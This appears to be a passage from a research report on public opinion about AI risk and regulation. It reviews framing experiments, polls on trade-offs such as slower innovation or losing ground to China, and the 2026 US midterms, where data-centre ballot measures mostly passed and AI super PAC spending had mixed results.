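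A 2006 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 165 comparisons, covering about 50,000 people, and found no general advantage for either warning about losses or promising gains, though campaigners often assume that warnings work better. Most of the messages concerned health and consumer choices, so the result applies only loosely to AI. It suggests that rewriting "testing will keep us safe" as "without testing we will be in danger" would achieve little.

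The most direct comparison of climate messages is an experiment on more than 13,000 Americans, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy*. It tested the ten most cited messages in the field. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. One of the most effective messages described the scientific consensus on climate change and warned readers about attempts to make it look disputed.

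A gain of 1 to 4 points could decide a referendum on a law with 50 per cent support, but it would not make an unpopular measure popular. The evidence from donations also suggests that people who change their answers are not much more willing to pay.

### Telling people that advanced AI is close

Researchers can test the effect of nearness more cleanly with AI than with climate change, because experts disagree so widely about when the most powerful systems will arrive that researchers can truthfully present different dates. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such a test in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by one of three dates: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. All four groups then said how worried they were about losing their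 jobs and whether they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter AI timelines generally did not increase worry about jobs or support for any of the policies tested. Reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but no more supportive of policies to address it. Only the group given a forecast of 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, the opposite of what impatience would lead us to expect. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have been easier to believe, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

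Menon and Zhang had drawn on construal level theory, which gives a reason to expect the opposite. It holds that people think abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood, and concretely about things that are near. People should therefore think of AI arriving in 2060 as a vague idea about the economy, but think of a particular job and mortgage if it arrives in 2026. On this reasoning, a nearer date should make people more worried and more eager for protection.

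Later research has cast doubt on the theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated two of its founding experiments and adapted them to the two other kinds of distance, with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The participants imagined actions as near or distant and chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of them, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

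The original effect of distance in time was 0.92 standard deviations, and the new one was 0.08. If we picked at random one person who imagined a distant event and one who imagined a near one, the first would give the more abstract answers 74 per cent of the time with the original effect and 52 per cent with the new one. Distance in space and likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect until the researchers allowed for some of the abstract descriptions also sounding more pleasant.

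Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think rather than how they behave, so nearness could still affect policy views in some other way. But the failure removes the main theoretical reason to expect the message "AI is coming soon" to persuade people. Barnfield's null result on voters' lifespans also weakens that expectation.

Menon and Zhang's null result is evidence against a large effect of timing, but it is compatible with the small effect in the Finnish study. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, or 4 to 5 points on a typical 100-point scale.

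The experiment also asked about jobs, not catastrophe. Someone who expects to lose a job can retrain or save, and may see that as their own responsibility. Basic income is also part of an old argument between left and right, whereas most people in 2024 had never considered whether the government should test AI models. Finally, the fieldwork took place in March 2024, before the events of 2026, including the disruption that followed Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast of powerful AI within two years may have sounded like hype then and would probably sound less so now, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to the same short timeline today.

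### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics of existential-risk campaigns argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

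Headlines about existential risk convinced people that AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms comes from the second experiment, where people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

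This counts against the idea that individual voters have a fixed amount of worry to divide among issues, but it doesn't settle whether lawmakers, regulators and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of days to divide among issues, even if voters can worry about more than one at once.

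Longer messages can move opinion further. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. One article described how AI would improve jobs, health care, policing and education. The other described errors, job losses and surveillance in the same areas. The table converts the main results, and those of Hoes and Gilardi, to 100-point scales. Since wording alone can shift answers in AI polls, differences of a point or two between the studies mean little.

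| Message | Effect on beliefs | Effect on support for federal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines about existential risk (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI seemed 6 to 7 points more capable of causing catastrophe | Not reported |
| Article on AI's harms | Expected effects of AI 13 points more negative | Up 3.5 points |
| Article on AI's benefits | Expected effects of AI 7 points more positive | No significant change |

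The article on harms changed people's beliefs about AI nearly four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. People can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that the government should act, or that it could. The article on benefits made people more optimistic about AI but did not reduce their support for regulation.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), a one-sentence warning had little effect on support for developing AI. Bingaman and colleagues told some Americans that AI might bring many dangers and even "spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of people who read no argument and 59 per cent of those who read that AI could improve lives. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

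### Jobs, children and weapons against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that was least likely to. Messages about jobs ranked first, closely followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

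Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives that resembles an AI takeover. The third explanation fits the history of the nuclear test ban, in which parents worried about fallout in their own children's teeth. The experiment did not test any of the three explanations.

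The method ranks messages against one another without a control group, so it can't show whether any theme raises support for a law. People are also poor judges of what would persuade them. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, which matches what Menon and Zhang found.

For catastrophic risk, a more important open question is whether concern about jobs and children would lead voters to demand measures against the most serious dangers too. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that it would, by making AI matter more to voters, but nobody has shown this. A parent alarmed by a chatbot's influence on a teenager might be satisfied by age limits, which would not stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Public pressure could fade once the visible harm had been dealt with, as it did when nuclear tests moved underground.

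Brodeur and two co-authors (2025) gave 2,142 people messages about AI's environmental impact. A negative message also raised support for regulating AI, and who delivered it made little difference. But these participants probably had rules on electricity and water use in mind, and a data centre that met such rules could still train a dangerous model.

Appeals to national security can work for or against restraint. In a 2018 experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, some Americans read about the risks of an AI arms race with China. They agreed more strongly with cooperating with China to avoid those dangers than with investing more in military AI. Other groups, including one that read an argument for American leadership, agreed about equally with both. Most people did not see the two policies as conflicting until a message explained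 the trade-off. Voters may likewise favour both safety rules and the race to build better models until someone makes them choose.

### An evening at Harvard

The only direct evidence from 2026 on a full argument about extinction comes from a public lecture at Harvard. In March, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

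On average, the 89 people who answered both surveys put the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The share who agreed that the danger should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

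This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, about half the 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and there was no control group. Attendees answered the second survey straight after hearing the argument, when some may have felt they ought to be convinced. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The most useful finding is the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject, since most voters are newcomers. But that finding rests on a group of 15, and newcomers who are easy to persuade may be just as easy for the other side to win back.

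### When opponents answer back

In most of these experiments, people read one side of the argument, had no reason to stop paying attention, and answered questions within minutes of reading it. A campaign for an AI law would face opponents with the money to reply.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond to competing arguments. When participants read strong arguments from both sides together, the effects largely cancelled out. When the arguments came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. A message that raises support by 3 points in a survey could therefore have no effect by polling day if the other side advertises last.

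For a 2022 study, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood surveyed the same Americans four times to test whether the effects of climate news fade and whether they survive rebuttal. Articles about climate science at first made people's beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action. The gains soon shrank, and sceptical opinion articles eroded them further. None of the AI experiments described here included a follow-up survey weeks later, so their effects are best treated as upper limits on the lasting effect of one exposure. A real campaign can repeat its message, which might make the effect last longer.

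The climate message that warned readers about fake disputes offers a possible defence, but it depended on a scientific consensus, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Campaigners can truthfully say that many experts take the danger seriously, but they cannot dismiss those who think it remote as a fringe. An opponent could easily find a distinguished scientist who thinks it is remote.

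Party loyalty can also weaken a message's effect, as it did with information about Canada's carbon rebates. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue. Arguments can do more to change people's minds while they have no party line to follow.

Framing experiments also measure whether people support a policy, not how much weight they give it when voting. If an advertisement changed nobody's opinion of a testing law but led one supporter in twenty to base their vote on it, a framing experiment would record no effect, even though the change would matter to a candidate in a close race.

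## What people say about AI regulation when it has a cost

A campaign for AI rules would start with a public already worried about AI. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

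Two other polls that month found similar worries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people feared humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 per cent). Forty-seven per cent said AI companies should slow down, and 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

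Americans' general concern about AI has lasted for several years. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, as chatbots became familiar. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, including in June 2026.

Agreement between left and right looks less secure. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may have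 discouraged conservatives from worrying, but the poll can't show whether it did.

### When the cost is slower AI

When pollsters ask about regulation, many mention a drawback, usually slower AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Eighty-one per cent said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

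These majorities show that safety standards have wide support, but not how much people would give up for them. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 77 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so for most of them slower AI was a benefit rather than a sacrifice.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The most careful test of a trade-off is a conjoint experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

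The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, described at similar length so that neither seemed more vivid.

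On average, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. This 12-percentage-point difference was about four times the effect of who developed the rules or whether they applied internationally.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so people could not choose between safety and innovation. In the other pairs, people chose the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time, still far from Quinnipiac's 81 to 14. Part of the difference comes from pooling countries, since the preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in India or China. Lundgren and Tallberg's main analysis also included people who had failed an attention check, and careless answers pull any result towards an even split.

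In this experiment, choosing safety meant giving up only an emphasis on innovation. The safety proposals did not mention higher prices, higher taxes or lost income, and respondents could assume that innovation would continue at about the same pace. The introduction to the workplace questions mentioned economic growth as a benefit of AI, but neither proposal specified how much growth the country would lose. The experiment therefore shows which goal people put first, but it provides very little evidence of what they would give up for it.

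In China, the estimated preference for safety was in the same direction as elsewhere but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the data are consistent with a weak preference or none. Yet China was among the countries where people agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. People may want the state to regulate AI to promote it, so general approval of "regulation" is weak evidence of support for restraint.

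Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Trust in government did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of restricting AI. The results may differ because the questions did. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation, and someone who distrusts the government can agree that it does while doubting that the government would carry out a specific slowdown or ban. If so, polls would pick up doubts about delivery only when they describe a particular policy.

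### Falling behind China and giving up control

Losing ground to China is a more convincing drawback than slower AI, because many Americans want their country to lead. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, published its own survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them.

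In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, but most also preferred stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive, so some must have been willing to give up something they wanted. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, about eight in ten voters favoured careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of China.

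The downside described in these questions still might never happen. A voter who doubts that safety tests would hand the lead to China can support them without expecting to give up much. Doubt about a policy's downsides can raise support for it, just as doubt about its benefits lowers support. Opponents of a real bill would try to convince voters that the downside was real, and could point to particular Chinese models that had overtaken American ones.

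Support for international cooperation on AI falls when it would require giving up national control. Fathom, an American AI governance non-profit that is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 people in January and February 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83 per cent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most tasks, until the risks were better understood, in a question that mentioned no trade-off. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 47 per cent supported international cooperation, and that fell to 34 per cent when cooperation would require the United States to cede control.

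The same survey made people choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, and 49 per cent chose coordination while 41 per cent preferred control. Republicans were the only group in Fathom's survey that preferred national control. It is hard to say whether true support is nearer 34 or 49 per cent. The first question drew attention to what the country would give up, while the second also made people consider the alternative.

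Fox News polling, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conduct together, found a similar division in May 2026. Fifty-one per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

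International agreement is the hardest part of AI risk policy for the public to accept, and possibly the most necessary if a dangerous model could come from any country. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement without these two leading AI powers would achieve little. As with nuclear testing, voters may approve of a treaty more readily than of the foreign inspectors needed to enforce it.

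### How the alternative changes support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that favours stronger oversight of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Most questions made people choose between two policies. In one of these, the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports, 66 per cent chose mandatory safety standards that would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. Another 21 per cent chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

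When the alternative was no regulation, voters preferred a ban by 63 per cent to 17. Many therefore supported a ban only because the question offered nothing between a ban and no rules. The table shows how much support for stopping more powerful AI depends on how the question is asked.

| Question | Source | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, instead of imposing mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |
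| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, instead of having no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 82% |

The policies, samples and dates differ somewhat, but a campaign could quote any of these figures accurately. The last one is probably too high, because the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some respondents agree with almost anything. A question that offers a realistic alternative is a better guide to what would happen when Congress debates several bills.

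Opinion on data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models, follows the same pattern. When people chose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent preferred the ban and 21 per cent preferred to allow the data centre. When its AI systems would be subject to safeguards, support for the same ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose to allow the data centre. The safeguards covered safety, security and transparency, but also job protections such as worker retraining, so some people may have been responding to the jobs rather than to safety.

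Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a comparable effect in December 2025. It tested two replies to the argument that data centres bring jobs and keep the country competitive with China. A call to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their share beat that argument by 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by 4.

Voters in these polls could choose the safeguards without giving up the jobs or the new models. The AI Policy Institute did not mention how much the standards would cost, who would pay, or whether the government could enforce them. The standards were also the middle option between a ban and no regulation, and people often choose a compromise when they know little about a subject. The result therefore measures support for making AI safer while development continues. A testing law that blocked popular products might lose some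 of these supporters.

### Prices, taxes and lost growth

None of these polls shows how support for AI rules changes when respondents would have to pay. Fathom came closest. Axios lists "increased costs for taxpayers" among the trade-offs Fathom tested, but the figures in Fathom's own summary concern other trade-offs. In that summary, 87 per cent considered accountability for AI harms important even if it created liability risks for companies, and 86 per cent considered verification important even if it slowed innovation. Companies would bear the liability directly, and many respondents would not mind slower innovation.

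There is therefore little evidence on the question that matters most to a politician, which is how much support AI rules would lose if voters had to pay for them. The Finnish tax results and the fate of household carbon prices suggest that a direct charge would reduce support. Nobody knows whether AI rules would lose as much, because voters might consider the danger more urgent or the charge might be very small.

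Lost growth is another cost missing from the polling. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults said growing the economy should be a highly important aim of the government's AI policy, while about half said this about promoting innovation. People may therefore react differently to "slower innovation" and "lower wages", even if economists expect one to cause the other, and a poll that asked only about innovation would not show this.

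At present, voters notice the costs of AI more than the costs of regulating it. Utility costs were the biggest worry about data centres in Navigator's poll, so restricting AI can look like a way to save money. Concern about costs may help campaigns against data centres, but it could reduce support for safety rules if those rules raised the price of AI services that people use for work.

A survey could measure how costs and delays affect support for an AI testing law. It could randomly vary the law's stated yearly cost to each household, for example $0, $20 or $200, or how long the law would delay new medical treatments. Respondents wouldn't actually pay, but they would have to consider a specific cost or delay.

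### When people expect the danger to arrive

Polls provide even less evidence about when the public expects AI to become dangerous. Pollsters usually ask whether AI might threaten humanity, without mentioning a date. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of Americans, the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, would arrive in five years. But AI could be dangerous without being sentient, and many people who expect sentient AI may not expect it to cause a catastrophe.

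People's expectations about daily life also suggest that they think change is near. In Change Research's February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70 per cent thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43 per cent expected the change to be negative and 25 per cent expected it to be positive, so about 30 per cent of all respondents expected AI to make their lives worse within five years. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

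If voters expect AI's worst dangers to arrive as soon as job losses, impatience should reduce their support for prevention only a little. But a person can expect AI to take their job by 2030 and still think human extinction is a century away, if it happens at all.

The polls also differ on which generation worries most. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those aged 60 or over. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If concern depended mainly on expecting to be alive when the danger arrived, younger people should worry more in both polls. The difference could come from the questions or the samples, since AP-NORC recruits its panel randomly and the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels.

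Pollsters could ask each respondent how likely an AI catastrophe is within 5, 20 and 50 years, and then whether they would support a costly law to reduce the risk. Researchers could then check whether people who expect a catastrophe sooner would pay more to prevent it.

### How much weight the polls can bear

Some findings change little when the question is worded differently. In February 2026, Pew asked almost the same question as AP-NORC but let people say they were not sure. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent. Sixteen per cent were not sure, and only 21 per cent said the pace was about right or too slow, compared with 35 per cent in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. This suggests that many people who seem content with the pace of AI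 have no firm opinion, while the worried majority is more certain.

Opinions on particular policies are probably less firm. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that most people don't have AI at the front of their minds, and that pollsters have to avoid technical terms. Few respondents will have thought about who would test an AI model, or what the government would do if one failed. Many will form an opinion as they answer, so the wording of the question will influence them more.

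Support among people who know little about AI policy would not necessarily collapse in a debate. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland asked Americans about five AI proposals under consideration in Congress. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals. This is better evidence than a single approval question because respondents had considered a reason to say no. But a survey cannot reproduce the effect of months of advertising or of a party leader telling supporters to oppose a bill.

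Sponsors' interests don't seem to explain the large majorities either. The AI Policy Institute, which favours oversight, found 71 per cent support for mandatory safety testing before release, less than the 86 per cent that Quinnipiac found for independent standards. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, found that people wanted both progress in AI and rules for its safety. Sponsors may have more influence over which questions pollsters ask, since a group that campaigns for AI rules has little reason to ask whether people would still support them if their taxes rose.

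The greatest weakness of polls is that respondents don't have to choose between policies. They can support AI safety, cheaper healthcare and lower taxes in the same interview, while a government has limited money and a legislature has limited time. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 per cent of all voters did both, which leaves a quarter who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

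People who answer this way may not really believe the prediction, or they may believe it but see nothing they could do. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical as long as people see no effect in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. Polls had shown that most Americans opposed overturning it, but not how much doing so would hurt Republicans in elections. Current polls on AI could likewise underestimate how many people would change their vote after a serious AI incident, and they cannot show which policies those voters would then demand.

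## How AI figured in the 2026 United States elections

Unlike polls, the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 show how Americans actually voted once AI had become a campaign issue. They chose a new Congress and many state governors, and voters in dozens of towns also decided whether companies could build data centres there. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that groups spending AI money struggled to turn it into victories.

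### What the ballot measures did

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 local contests over data centres. Voters sided against development in 40 of them, approving 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres.

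The approved measures differed in strength. Bonatesta lists five full bans and 12 partial ones. Some of the Ohio bans apply only to data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Other measures imposed a temporary halt, limited energy use or required voter approval before construction, and some only advised local officials to restrict building (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). All of them concerned whether and how companies could build data centres, not whether anyone should test AI models or slow their development.

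Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centre development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Stokes found that people living near wind turbines in Ontario similarly punished the governing party, but there the opponents were a local minority.

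These towns were not a random sample. Citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably where people were already angry, and 28 of the 41 were in Ohio and Illinois. Even so, the result looks much like national opinion. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The poll matched the votes, probably because the two questions were nearly the same. No ballot measure has yet tested whether polls on AI safety also match votes.

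### Why voters opposed data centres

Most of the evidence on voters' reasons comes from campaigners, reporters, focus groups and national polls, so it is less exact than the vote counts. Whalen reports that activists complained about energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) adds complaints about local control and how fast companies are building for AI.

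In a Harvard poll described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 66 per cent of respondents thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58 per cent thought it would increase pollution. Nearly two-thirds also thought it would create long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. Opposition was more closely associated with beliefs about local character than with beliefs about power prices. That makes sense, since a town's ban keeps the building away but may not prevent higher electricity prices if the company builds in the next town on the same grid.

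Many voters were therefore probably willing to give up jobs to keep a data centre out. This is closer to a real sacrifice than anything in the polls on AI regulation, though the people who voted for a ban may have been those who expected few jobs.

Distrust of AI itself seems to have played a smaller part, but it is hard to separate from other objections to data centres. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* describes an April 2026 survey that used two versions of a question. When the wording mentioned that data centres power technologies such as AI, 35 per cent supported building them and 55 per cent opposed it. When it mentioned only storing and processing data, 37 per cent supported building them and 51 per cent opposed it. The small difference suggests that AI wasn't the main objection, but it could also mean that most people already knew data centres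 were used for AI.

Some voters' objections to data centres were about technology companies more generally. In a discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said focus group participants had called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some had wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing their complaints about bills and water as irrational.

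Attitudes to the president also affected support for data centres. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that plans for new ones drew less support when the survey question mentioned Trump.

### What AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supports candidates from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and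 Senate seats.

More than a quarter of that sum went to a single race, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Because both men campaigned on AI safety, the result is little evidence of whether the issue wins or loses votes.

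In November, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates in seats that were already safe for them. The table covers competitive races in which AI groups spent money during the primary or the general election. It draws on White's (2026) tally in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and on Stan. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran a pro-AI advertisement in Kansas.

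| Race | AI group and the side it took | Amount | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for the Republican | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for the Republican in the primary | $509,000 | Lost in November |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republicans | About $2.1 million in all | Lost all four |
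| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for the Republican in the primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for the Republican in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against the Republican | $600,000 | Won |

Eight of the nine Republicans in these races lost, including one whom the pro-safeguards network had helped. A candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did.

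The $250 million headline figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is not a measure of AI's defeat, because $170 million of it is cryptocurrency money. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

Leading the Future and Public First spent over $50 million in nearly 50 races, but *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that their television and digital advertisements largely left out AI. Both networks apparently judged that other issues would sway more voters. Voters heard far more about data centres, as Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements about them, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

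### How much AI weighed in the vote

Estimates of AI's importance to voters run from 1 per cent to 56 per cent, depending on the question.

| What voters were asked | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
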